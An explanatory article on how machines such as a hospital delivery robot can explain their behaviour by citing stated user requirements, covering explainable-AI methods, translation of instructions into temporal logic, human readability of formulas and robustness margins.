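# Explaining machine behaviour by the stated requirement that was under pressure

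## What does it mean to explain a machine's behaviour by a stated requirement?

A requirement-based explanation accounts for what a machine did by naming a requirement, which is a condition on its behaviour that a user or operator has stated, such as a deadline or a place to avoid. An example is "I took the longer route because you told me to keep one metre from people." The machine may be a robot, a program that plans routes or schedules, or an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools. The operator is the person who gives the machine its task, supervises it and can step in. Requirement-based explanation is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, where several other kinds of explanation are better known.

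For example, a nurse gives a hospital delivery robot three requirements: arrive within 10 minutes (R1), stay at least 1.0 m from people (R2), and keep out of the ward corridor (R3). The robot has three possible routes and looks for the fastest one that meets every requirement.

| Route | Time | Closest approach to a person | Ward corridor | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lobby | 7 min | 0.6 m | avoids it | R2 |
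| B, ward corridor | 7.5 min | 1.5 m | uses it | R3 |
| C, service corridor | 9.5 min | 1.2 m | avoids it | none |

The robot takes C. The nurse knows that the lobby is quicker and wants to know why the robot went the other way.

### Four answers to the nurse

One possible answer is a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. This requires a learned model, so suppose that the robot scores its routes with a neural network that takes camera images as input. The nurse might then see a bright patch over a visitor standing in the lobby. She would learn that the visitor affected the result, but the patch would look much the same whether the robot was keeping its distance or had mistaken the visitor for a pillar. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, put saliency maps among the explanations that identify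 which attributes a system used without showing how it used them. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, also object that when a machine acts over time, marking the features behind one action doesn't show how that action serves the longer-term objective. In this example, the map wouldn't show how turning away from the lobby fits into the robot's whole route.

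A confidence score is a machine's numerical estimate of how likely it is to be right or to succeed. The robot might display 0.94 as the probability that it will arrive on time by route C. A nurse waiting for an urgent delivery may care more about how sure the machine is than about why it took the detour. But the score does not explain the detour, and route A could easily have scored higher. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, treat confidence as a useful addition to an explanation, for instance how firmly the system held the belief behind its decision.

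A free-text rationale states a model's reasons in ordinary language, written before or after it acts. The nurse might read, "I chose the service corridor because it is quieter at this hour and I wanted to avoid disturbing patients." Systems that write such rationales already guide people. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a language model receives data about the obstacles around a robotic guide dog, and in some versions about its path as well, and writes an explanation of at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). A rationale can be correct, and can even mention R2, but its fluency is not evidence of whether it is correct.

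The requirement-based explanation would be: "The lobby is two and a half minutes faster, but it would have taken me within 0.6 m of a person, and you told me to stay at least 1.0 m away. The ward corridor is faster too, but you told me to keep out of it." From this, the user learns which of their requirements led the robot to take this route. The explanation cites two requirements because the lobby and the ward corridor fail for different reasons. It also depends on the robot's aim of finding the fastest route, which is not one of the three requirements but is the reason the chosen route counts as a detour.

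Unlike the bright patch on the saliency map, this answer points to a setting the nurse can change. She chose the 1.0 m figure. If half a metre is enough in the lobby, she can tell the robot so, and it will go that way next time.

It is tempting to describe the requirement that such an explanation names as the one that was "under pressure", but the phrase has three meanings:

- The requirement was close to being broken, as the deadline is on route C, with half a minute to spare.
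- The requirement conflicted with others, so that nothing the machine could do would meet them all, as would happen here if the nurse cut the deadline to 9 minutes.
- The requirement changed what the machine chose, as R2 did, since without it the robot would have gone through the lobby.

Even in this small example, the requirement closest to being broken, the deadline (R1), had no effect on the choice. The robot would still take route C if R1 were deleted. If the robot always cited the requirement with the least room left, it would have cited the deadline, and the nurse would have extended it without changing the route.

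### Faithful and useful

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and notes that many researchers conflate the two. In its example of plausibility without guaranteed faithfulness, a separate component trained on human-written explanations produces text about a model's decisions, similar to a free-text rationale.

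An explanation is useful if it helps a person do something better, such as predict, choose, correct or step in, whether or not they like it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines this usefulness in terms of a decision task, which consists of the actions open to a person, the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. The behavioural value of an explanation is the difference that giving it to people makes to how well they decide. For the nurse, the actions might be to relax R2 or leave it alone, and the unknown state might be whether relaxing it would free a faster route.

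Guo and colleagues also prove something that looks odd at first. A perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and its output gains nothing from an explanation computed from those same inputs and output. In their notation *R* is the best achievable expected score, *X* the inputs, *Ŷ* the model's output and *Z* the explanation, and the result is

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

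So in that setting, an explanation can help only because people don't infer everything they could from the information they have. A nurse with the route table, the list of requirements and enough time could work out the reason for the detour herself. In practice she has probably never seen the table, in which case the explanation also gives her new facts.

Faithfulness and usefulness can each occur without the other. Suppose cleaners closed the lobby last month and nobody reopened it on the delivery robot's map, so the robot never considers route A. Its software still cites R2 whenever someone is standing in the lobby, which is busy all day. The nurse reads the explanation, expects the slow route and plans her deliveries around it, and she is right every time. The explanation is useful to her but unfaithful. It would mislead her only if she relaxed R2, because the robot would still take the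 slow route.

Now suppose the same robot instead prints the contents of its memory at every step of its search. Sheh and Monteath give the memory dump as the limiting case of an explanation drawn from a system's own processing. The printout would record exactly how the search ruled out the closed lobby, but the nurse could not use it.

Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about useful but unfaithful explanations with a hypothetical program that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers, but people using it would do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn against measuring faithfulness by how well users perform. They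 also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation that works must also be faithful. When a service robot has only surprised someone, Sheh and Monteath think it may be better to give an explanation the user will understand or accept than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they require the true reason. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, rejects plausible after-the-fact stories and accepts only genuine insight into why an agent acted. Winikoff and colleagues largely agree, and think an invented explanation can be worse than none. The stricter view looks right for requirement-based explanations, because an operator may respond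 to them by changing a requirement. The nurse with the outdated map, for example, could predict her robot's behaviour but could not correct it.

### Where the idea comes from

Explanations that name requirements grew out of at least three lines of research, which overlap only in part.

One is requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is supposed to do. Requirements were traditionally kept in documents that the running program did not use. Around 2010, researchers working on software that reconfigures itself as conditions change proposed keeping the requirements inside the running system. *Requirements reflection* set out the aim of software that can reason about, explain and modify its requirements as it runs. *Requirements-Aware Systems* added the aim of tracking how fully the system satisfies each requirement.

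In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues then argued outright that the best way to explain such a system's behaviour is by how it satisfies its requirements. They illustrate this with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner that has two conflicting requirements, to avoid tripping people up and to keep energy costs low. Cleaning at night is cheaper, but somebody may get up in the dark. The robot therefore cleans at night, assuming there is no tripping hazard, and switches to cleaning when the apartment is empty if that assumption fails. The owners find that it costs more to run than they expected. The robot explains that it has to avoid creating a tripping hazard, and that it could not clean at night because the occupants kept waking up and turning on the lights. The owners now understand the bill but still dislike it, so they ask for the robot to give up on night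 cleaning only after two interrupted nights in a row. The explanation has led them to a specific rule they want to revise, much as the delivery robot's answer would lead the nurse to her 1.0 m.

Another line is explainable planning, which deals with programs that work out a sequence of actions from a model of the task. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

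1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
3. Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan now?
6. Why do I not need to replan now?

They dismiss "because it got me closer to the goal" as obvious. Someone who asks why a planner did one thing usually has a different action in mind, so a good answer shows either that the alternative has a flaw or that it is no better than the actual plan. The planner needs a metric to compare the two, since one plan may take longer but cost less. They propose running the plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserting the user's action, planning onwards from there and comparing the results. This can fail because the planner may simply undo the user's action and return to its original plan.

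Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn questions like this into new planning problems with an added restriction. "Why not the lobby?" would become the problem of finding a route that uses the lobby. Neither paper limits its answers to the user's stated requirements, and a flaw could also be a higher plan cost. In the delivery robot's explanation, the flaw is a broken requirement.

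The remaining line of work concerns agents that follow norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes norms as implicit or explicit legal, social or ethical guidelines that mark actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Langley gave the name "justified agency" to following society's norms and explaining one's activities in those terms. In one of his examples, a pedestrian says he took an indirect path to avoid walking across a neighbour's lawn. This is nearly the delivery example with a pedestrian in place of the robot, except that the pedestrian did not need to be told to keep off the lawn.

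Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built a working version in a small simulated shop. A robot has to bring home a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one of them. Its rule against leaving with anything it has not paid for takes absolute priority over the shopping, so it buys only the glasses. When the user asks why it did not leave with everything, the program constructs an alternative in which the robot takes both items, checks it against the rules, and replies that the robot could have done so "but that would have broken more important rules". The user can then ask which rules, and why breaking them would have been worse.

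### What has to exist first

This kind of explanation works only if someone has stated the requirements in a form that a machine can check. The robot needs a clock to check R1, a sensor that can find people and measure the distance to them for R2, and a map with the ward corridor marked on it for R3. "Be considerate to patients" is a good instruction for a human porter, but the robot could not accurately cite it until someone had broken it down into conditions like these. Bencomo and colleagues had to do this for the vacuum cleaner, which cannot sense a "tripping hazard". They split the assumption into smaller ones until they reached two that the robot could monitor: a constant light level and no knocks to its inertial sensor. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* makes the related recommendation that developers of real-world systems explicitly specify requirements for testability, so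 that the finished system supports meaningful explanation and diagnosis.

The machine also has to keep a record that ties each decision to a requirement. In *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025) criticise existing methods for explaining decisions by the program's actual behaviour without referring to what people asked of it, although the two may differ. Their system logs each decision with its trigger, the agent's beliefs at the time, the criteria it applied, the action it took and the identifier of the requirement that contains those criteria. They demonstrate this with an agent that fetches coffee. When asked why it chose the kitchen, the agent reports that a staff card was available, that it had no money and that a colleague was not in her office, and it cites the written requirement that makes the kitchen an option under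 those conditions.

People who instruct AI models in ordinary language rarely give them a numbered list of requirements. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the user's request into small requirements that can each be checked independently. From the agent's log, the framework records at each step whether the agent acted as though a requirement was settled and whether the log contains evidence that it was. If the agent moves on without evidence, the two records don't match. The list of requirements is an interpretation of the request, so if the splitting goes wrong, the explanation will refer to a requirement that the user never had.

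Even a complete list in a formal language still depends on assumptions. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) presents its method as the first to explain a planner's choices by appeal to the planner's own rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. The method needs a priority and a weight for every rule, and an environment that the agent knows fully and in which each action has exactly one outcome. A hospital lobby is not such an environment. The 0.6 m in the robot's answer to the nurse is a prediction about a visitor who may have sat down somewhere else before the robot would have arrived.

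## How does a stated requirement become a rule that a machine can check and a person can read?

Suppose the nurse gives the delivery robot a new distance requirement: "Always stay a metre from people until you reach the ward." She wants the robot to come closer once it arrives, because she has to take the medicine from its tray. Before a planner can use her sentence, it has to become a formula with one exact meaning.

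### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the form of temporal logic that uses yes-or-no conditions. It treats a run of the robot as a sequence of states, and each state as the set of simple statements true at that moment. The nurse's sentence needs only two such statements: *clear*, true when nobody is within a metre of the robot, and *ward*, true when the robot is at the ward. LTL combines statements with connectives such as "and", "if" and "not" (¬), and with operators that refer to time.

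| Operator | Symbol | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G *p* | *p* is true now and in every later state | G ¬*corridor*: keep out of the ward corridor |
| eventually | F *p* | *p* is true now or in some later state | F *ward*: get to the ward |
| until | *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true in every state before that | *clear* U *ward* |

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) treats "until" as the basic operator and defines "eventually" and "always" from it. "Eventually *p*" is short for "true until *p*", and "always *p*" is short for "not eventually not *p*".

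The last example in the table is the nurse's sentence. To check it, a program looks through the run for the first state in which the robot is at the ward, then confirms that nobody was within a metre in any earlier state. The rule omits the word "always" because "until" already covers every state before arrival.

The formula also settles two points that the sentence left open. The distance condition stops applying in the state where the robot arrives, and the robot must eventually arrive. If the lift breaks down and the robot waits in the basement forever, it has broken the rule, even though it is well away from everyone. A nurse who did not intend that would want the "weak until" operator (W), which keeps the same distance condition without requiring arrival.

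LTL has no metres or minutes in it. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the yes-or-no statements with measured quantities that must stay on one side of a threshold, and it can attach a time window to each operator. If *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person and *w* is the distance left to the ward, then

(*d* ≥ 1.0) U₀₋₁₀ (*w* ≤ 0)

requires the robot to reach the ward within 10 minutes and to keep a metre from people until it does. Because the formula contains measurements, a program can also compute a margin from it, meaning how far the run was from breaking the rule.

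Swapping two symbols can change what a rule requires. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must avoid an epoxy floor, but they print the condition as ¬G *epoxy*. That means "not always on the epoxy", so the robot satisfies it by being off the epoxy once. The condition for avoiding the floor is G ¬*epoxy*, "always not on the epoxy". The same mistake in the nurse's rule about the ward corridor would let the robot use the corridor every day.

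Slips like this are easy to miss. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, even though some of the audience knew the logic.

### How well language models translate

Hospital staff won't write these formulas, so researchers use language models to translate ordinary instructions into them. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) used three sets of instructions to compare two large commercial models with their own small translator, which runs on a laptop or a Raspberry Pi. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula.

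| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 errands for a robot that visits places and handles objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences whose formulas have shapes absent from the small translator's training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

For the second set, the small translator builds each formula from the outside in, choosing one symbol for each open position. One instruction tells a robot that each time it is at street 5, parking lot 2 becomes off limits until it gets to house 4. The translator should choose "always", then "if … then", then fill the two sides of the conditional, and so on down to the place names. The result is

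G (*street_5* → (¬*parking_lot_2* U *house_4*)).

The translator can choose only symbols that fit, so every formula it produces is grammatical, but it can still be the wrong formula. On this set, where sentences have conditions inside other conditions, even the commercial models got about a quarter of the sentences wrong. The nurse's instruction would have this nested form if she added "whenever you are carrying medicine".

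A formula can also have the right logical structure but refer to the wrong things. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example, "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." The robot's vocabulary has only *backpack* and *loading_dock*, so the translator has to match the words. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time in the paper's three test settings. When the names also had to be right, its scores fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue and 39% for a warehouse. GinSign, which first picks the action and then considers only objects or places of a type that the action can take, scored between 93% and 98%. In a hospital with six wards, a translator would likewise have to match "the ward" to a particular one.

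Other test results are much worse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and found that it mistranslated 48% of a benchmark's instructions. The benchmark itself probably accounts for some of these errors. It pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas. Also, a model trained specifically for this kind of translation made errors on only about 2% of the instructions, which suggests that twenty examples do not convey all of the benchmark's conventions. But a new robot has a similar difficulty with its user's habits of speech, which are also conventions and of which it has seen few examples.

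### Declining to translate, or asking

A translator that sometimes makes mistakes is less dangerous if it can withhold doubtful answers. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use examples with known answers to set a cutoff for doubt, so that the error rate on new cases stays below a limit chosen in advance.

Wang and colleagues give each translation a suspicion score from two sources. One language model turns the formula back into English and another judges how well the result matches the original instruction. Separately, the translator repeats its work five times, and disagreement among the five versions raises the score. They then calibrate:

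1. Translate a set of instructions whose correct formulas are known, and score each translation.
2. For each possible cutoff, count the translations that score at or below it and are wrong.
3. Choose the highest cutoff at which (that count + 1) ÷ (number of instructions + 1) is no more than the chosen limit.
4. Accept a new translation if it scores at or below the cutoff, and otherwise abstain.

With 200 calibration instructions and a limit of 10%, the cutoff may let through at most 19 mistakes.

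The limit caps accepted mistakes as a share of all incoming instructions, and the system may abstain on most of those. With GPT-5.2 translating into STL and a 10% limit, the system accepted only 34.7% of translations. If accepted mistakes make up 10% of all instructions, they make up about 29% of the accepted ones, so an operator who took "at most 10% wrong" to describe the rules her robot was following would be badly misled. The gap is smaller with a better translator. On a related language for spatial tasks, the system accepted 89% of translations from a translator that was wrong about 15% of the time.

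Checking whether repeated translations agree is also a weak test by itself. The translations were wrong in 77.8% of cases where the five STL versions disagreed, but also in 37.5% of cases where they agreed.

In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that asks for help instead of abstaining. It builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it samples several answers from a language model and uses conformal prediction to keep a set that should contain the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it and continues. If there are more, it consults a second model and keeps the answers that both allow, and if that still leaves a choice, it asks the user. They report 99% correct translations with a user-help rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from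 36.5% to 4%.

Both guarantees depend on new instructions resembling the calibration examples. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on one level of difficulty and tested on another, the rate of accepted mistakes reached 15.1%, above the 10% limit. A filter for unusual instructions lowered the rate in five of six such tests, but not in the worst one. The method of Sundarsingh and colleagues also relies on the user to pick the right answer, which may mean choosing between "always" and "until".

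### A fluent explanation that cites the wrong rule

Suppose a translator gives the nurse's word "always" an operator of its own and produces

(G *clear*) U *ward*.

Unless the robot starts at the ward, this formula holds only if nobody comes within a metre of it, before or after it arrives. The robot travels to the ward as she wanted and stops a metre short of her. When she steps forward to take the medicine, it backs away. She asks why, and it replies that she told it always to stay a metre from people.

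The reply is fluent and repeats her own word. It is also faithful, since the formula it refers to did produce the behaviour, but that formula does not express the rule she meant.

Reading the formula back to her might not expose the mistake, because a symbol-by-symbol reading gives "always stay a metre from people until you reach the ward", which is exactly what she said. Greenman and colleagues noticed the same problem when they asked people to put formulas into English. Someone can turn "Red U Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" without showing whether they have understood it. This formula could likewise score well on back-translation despite being wrong. People make this mistake as well as machines, and the catalogue of errors that Greenman and colleagues compiled includes "always *x*, until *y*" in place of "*x* until *y*".

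### Can people read the rules?

If the nurse could read the formula, she could catch the error before the robot set off. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) builds on this hope with LIMP, a system that turns an instruction into explicit task constraints and lets people inspect the robot's interpretation. Many researchers go further and describe temporal logic as inherently interpretable.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined the evidence behind the belief that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social science in support of their approach. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

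They then ran a test themselves. The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups that work on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Each saw 30 cases drawn at random from 60. A case showed a grid with a blue and sometimes a red team playing capture the flag, together with a set of STL constraints on blue's movements. Blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants had to choose between three answers:

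- The constraints are valid: every plan that satisfies them wins the game for blue.
- They are invalid because no plan can satisfy them.
- They are invalid because some plan satisfies them and blue still loses.

Participants practised with feedback beforehand and earned more for correct answers. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%. A more telling comparison is 50%, the score a participant could expect from answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 cases were valid.

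Participants tended to judge the constraints valid. They were usually right when the constraints were valid and usually wrong when the constraints allowed blue to lose, with a large difference between right and wrong answers in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is the worse kind of error for anyone checking a robot, because it leads them to overlook failures.

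The form of the constraints made no significant difference to participants' scores. Some cases showed the raw formula, some an indented English version with every symbol spelled out, and some a decision tree. Participants preferred the English but did no better with it. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, although all the formulas were short by the standards of real robots, with 17 to 49 symbols. Participants who knew more about formal methods scored modestly higher (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the subject were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

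Siu and colleagues ask their field to stop asserting that formal specifications are inherently interpretable, and their evidence justifies this. They do not claim to have measured how people would perform with a real robot, where they would know the system better and have more to lose.

Training has not yet fixed the problem. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, a follow-up that shares one author with the first study, tested 55 people on a similar game with longer formulas and only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group simply answered. The other two groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the constraints, either three that won to answer "valid" or one that lost to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program also checked that the routes obeyed the constraints. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not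 differ significantly. This is not clearly an improvement on 45%, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. The scoring may also have hidden some benefit from the program's checks, because participants in that group could guess after three failed attempts, but even a correct guess counted as wrong.

Greenman and colleagues studied much shorter LTL formulas, about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and so could see which operators people get wrong. Over two years they tested three groups of students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had met LTL before. In the rounds for which they report rates, students made errors in 23% to 24% of their translations from LTL into English and in 47% of those from English into LTL. The researchers' rates were 15% and 28%. Several of the misunderstandings would matter to the nurse:

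- Many people think "*p* until *q*" is satisfied if *q* never happens. Half of one student group made this mistake, as did 9 of the 11 students who reasoned aloud. They would say that the robot stuck in the basement had kept the rule.
- Some think *p* has to stop when *q* begins. They would expect the robot to come within a metre of somebody as soon as it arrived.
- When writing formulas, people most often leave out "always". "If you are carrying medicine, keep the lid shut", written without it, applies only to the first state of the run.

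### Is one cited rule easier?

An operator who receives a requirement-based explanation sees one requirement and one piece of behaviour, and has to judge whether the requirement accounts for the behaviour. Siu and colleagues asked their participants a far broader question, about every plan that a set of constraints would allow.

The closest evidence on the smaller question comes from another part of their study, in which Greenman and colleagues asked people whether a single sequence of states satisfied a short formula. The misconceptions they tabulate appeared in 64 of 513 answers from one group of students and in 4 of 116 from the researchers. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these data and agree that people did better here than in their own experiment, though they note that people had two possible answers instead of three and that everyone had some training. They also found signs of the same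 lean towards "yes", as people had more difficulty with sequences that broke the formula.

A nurse can surely follow the reply "I took the service corridor because you told me to stay a metre from people." But she cannot easily notice that the rule behind the words is different from the one she had in mind, and a tendency to answer "yes" will not help her. Putting the rule in English doesn't remove the difficulty. Hurley and colleagues deliberately left out English versions because earlier experiments by Vinter and others had found that people reading a specification in ordinary language fall back on everyday rules of thumb and stop reasoning logically.

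The task grows again when she acts on the explanation. If she relaxes the one-metre requirement to half a metre, she needs to know what else the robot might now do, which means considering every plan the new rules allow.

Examples may work better than wording. Siu and colleagues recommend showing specifications alongside example runs, and asking people which of several specifications is right instead of whether a single one is. With STL Debugger, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), users write a formula, use examples to inspect its meaning, and revise it if it differs from what they intended. The researchers who used it to formalise traffic scenarios found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. Participants in the follow-up study gained little from drawing their own examples, but they had to work out which ones would be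 revealing. A machine that has two candidate translations can look for a run that satisfies one but not the other. It could then show the nurse a short animation of the robot arriving at the ward and backing away from her outstretched hand, with the question "Is this what you want?"

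## How can a machine measure which requirement is closest to being broken?

Under the nurse's original three requirements, route C gets the delivery robot to the ward half a minute before its deadline (R1) and keeps it 0.2 m further from people than she asked (R2). Both figures are margins, and signal temporal logic (STL) has rules for computing a margin for any of its formulas. This margin, called "robustness" in the technical literature, is positive when the behaviour meets the requirement and negative when the behaviour breaks it.

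### From one measurement to a whole rule

The computation starts with the simplest conditions and works outwards.

| Part of the rule | Margin |
|---|---|
| a simple condition, such as *d* ≥ 1.0 | the measurement minus the threshold, *d* − 1.0 |
| not *p* | the margin of *p* with its sign reversed |
| *p* and *q* | the smaller of the two margins |
| *p* or *q* | the larger of the two margins |
| always *p* | the smallest margin *p* has at any moment in the time window |
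| eventually *p* | the largest margin *p* has at any moment in the time window |

The margin of a rule joined by "and" is the minimum of its parts' margins, because one failure breaks the whole rule, while "or" takes the maximum, because one success satisfies it. Likewise, "always" takes the minimum across time steps and "eventually" takes the maximum. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone that must stay at least 5 m up for three time steps and flies at 6.0, 3.0 and 5.5 m. Its margins are 1.0, −2.0 and 0.5, so the margin of the rule is −2.0.

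*Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) points out that the closer a margin is to zero, the smaller the change in the measurements that would reverse the verdict. Taking minimums and maximums never magnifies an error. If every distance reading on route C is accurate to within 0.1 m, R2's margin of 0.2 m is also accurate to within 0.1 m, so the robot has certainly kept the rule.

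"Until" needs both operations. For "*p* until *q*", the machine considers each moment *t* at which *q* might end the wait. It takes the smaller of *q*'s margin at *t* and *p*'s smallest margin up to *t*, and then picks the *t* that makes this number largest:

margin(*p* U *q*) = max over *t* of min( *q* at *t*, smallest *p* up to *t* ).

This gives an odd result for the formula that required the robot to keep a metre from people until it reached the ward within 10 minutes. The formula expressed arrival as *w* ≤ 0, where *w* is the distance left to travel. The margin of that condition is −*w*, which reaches its maximum of zero when the robot arrives. The margin of the whole formula is therefore zero for every successful delivery, whether it took four minutes or nine and a half. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a margin of zero as inconclusive.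 To show that the slower delivery had half a minute to spare, a designer has to measure the arrival time *a* directly and use the condition *a* ≤ 10, which has the margin 10 − *a*.

### Tracing a margin back to its source

A number such as 0.2 explains little by itself, but the machine can trace how it was produced because every step of the computation picks out one value. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes how to find the moment responsible, and retracing the same steps also identifies the condition.

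Suppose that on route C the robot is 3.0 m from the nearest person at the start, 1.2 m from a porter beside the linen store at minute 4, and 2.5 m from anyone at the lift. R3, the rule about the ward corridor, contains no measurement, so suppose its designer uses the distance to the corridor entrance, which never drops below 3 m. The machine then works backwards:

1. "And" joins the three requirements. Their margins are 0.5, 0.2 and 3, and the smallest belongs to R2.
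2. R2 is an "always" rule. Its margins along the way are 2.0, 0.2 and 1.5, and the smallest occurs at minute 4.
3. At minute 4 only the simple condition *d* ≥ 1.0 remains, so the search stops.

The robot can now report that its tightest moment was beside the linen store, where it passed a porter with 20 cm to spare.

Nested rules need more care because the worst starting moment may not be when the signal sets the margin. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds and requires a signal to reach at least zero at some point between one and three seconds later. The worst starting moment is second 2, but the signal value that sets the margin is at second 3. Lowering the signal there reduces the margin from 0.6 to 0.54. An engineer given an explanation that cited second 2 would look at the wrong part of the recording.

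To find failures, a language model proposes throttle and brake settings for a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and a simulator returns the margin. One proposal peaks at 119.6, about 0.4 short of a failure. The model then receives this margin, along with the time and speed that determined it. On a set of standard problems, prompts that included such details about what determined the margin generally led to failures in fewer attempts than prompts without them, which is some evidence that the diagnosis helps anyone trying to change the behaviour. However, when two conditions tie, the procedure keeps only one, so an explanation built on it would leave out a requirement that was just as close to being broken.

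Some researchers replace the minimum with a kind of average, which makes optimisation easier but diagnosis worse. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider two conditions with margins of −100 and 0.1. One averaging method combines them into −50, which halves the apparent failure and hides which condition failed. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) note in *Video2STL* that smooth substitutes for the minimum can even give a broken rule a positive margin, and they use a version that preserves the sign.

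### The answer depends on the scale

Step 1 of the delivery diagnosis compared half a minute with 0.2 m, and there is no good reason to compare a time with a distance. If the robot measured distance in centimetres, R2's margin would be 20 and the machine would name R1 instead.

| How the machine compares margins | R1, deadline | R2, distance | Requirement named |
|---|---|---|---|
| in minutes and metres | 0.5 | 0.2 | R2 |
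| in minutes and centimetres | 0.5 | 20 | R1 |
| as a share of the threshold (10 min, 1.0 m) | 5% | 20% | R1 |
| as a share of the usual range (15 min, 8 m) | 3.3% | 2.5% | R2 |
| as a share of the threshold, with distance five times as important | 5% | 4% | R2 |

The behaviour is the same in every row. In the fourth row, we assume that deliveries in this hospital take up to 15 minutes and that the robot can detect people up to 8 m away.

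This problem comes with the standard definition. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, observe that the margin of a formula that mixes physical units has no direct physical meaning. They suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating bounds, as in the fourth row. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) shows why some such scaling is necessary. Its robot must have a position above 5, on a scale of 0 to 10, and a battery level above 30, on a scale of 0 to 100. At position 6, the overall margin is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100. Dividing by the ranges separates these cases. At 31, the battery's margin is 0.01 and the position's is 0.1, so the battery is ten times closer to its limit.

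Dividing by the wrong range creates a new error. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a rule about a car's speed and engine revolutions, for which one run has a margin of 45. That margin refers to speed, where 45 is a comfortable gap. But revolutions run into the thousands, so dividing by a range wide enough for both quantities turns 45 into about 0.02, which makes the car seem close to breaking the rule. To fix this, the paper divides by the range of a single sub-condition.

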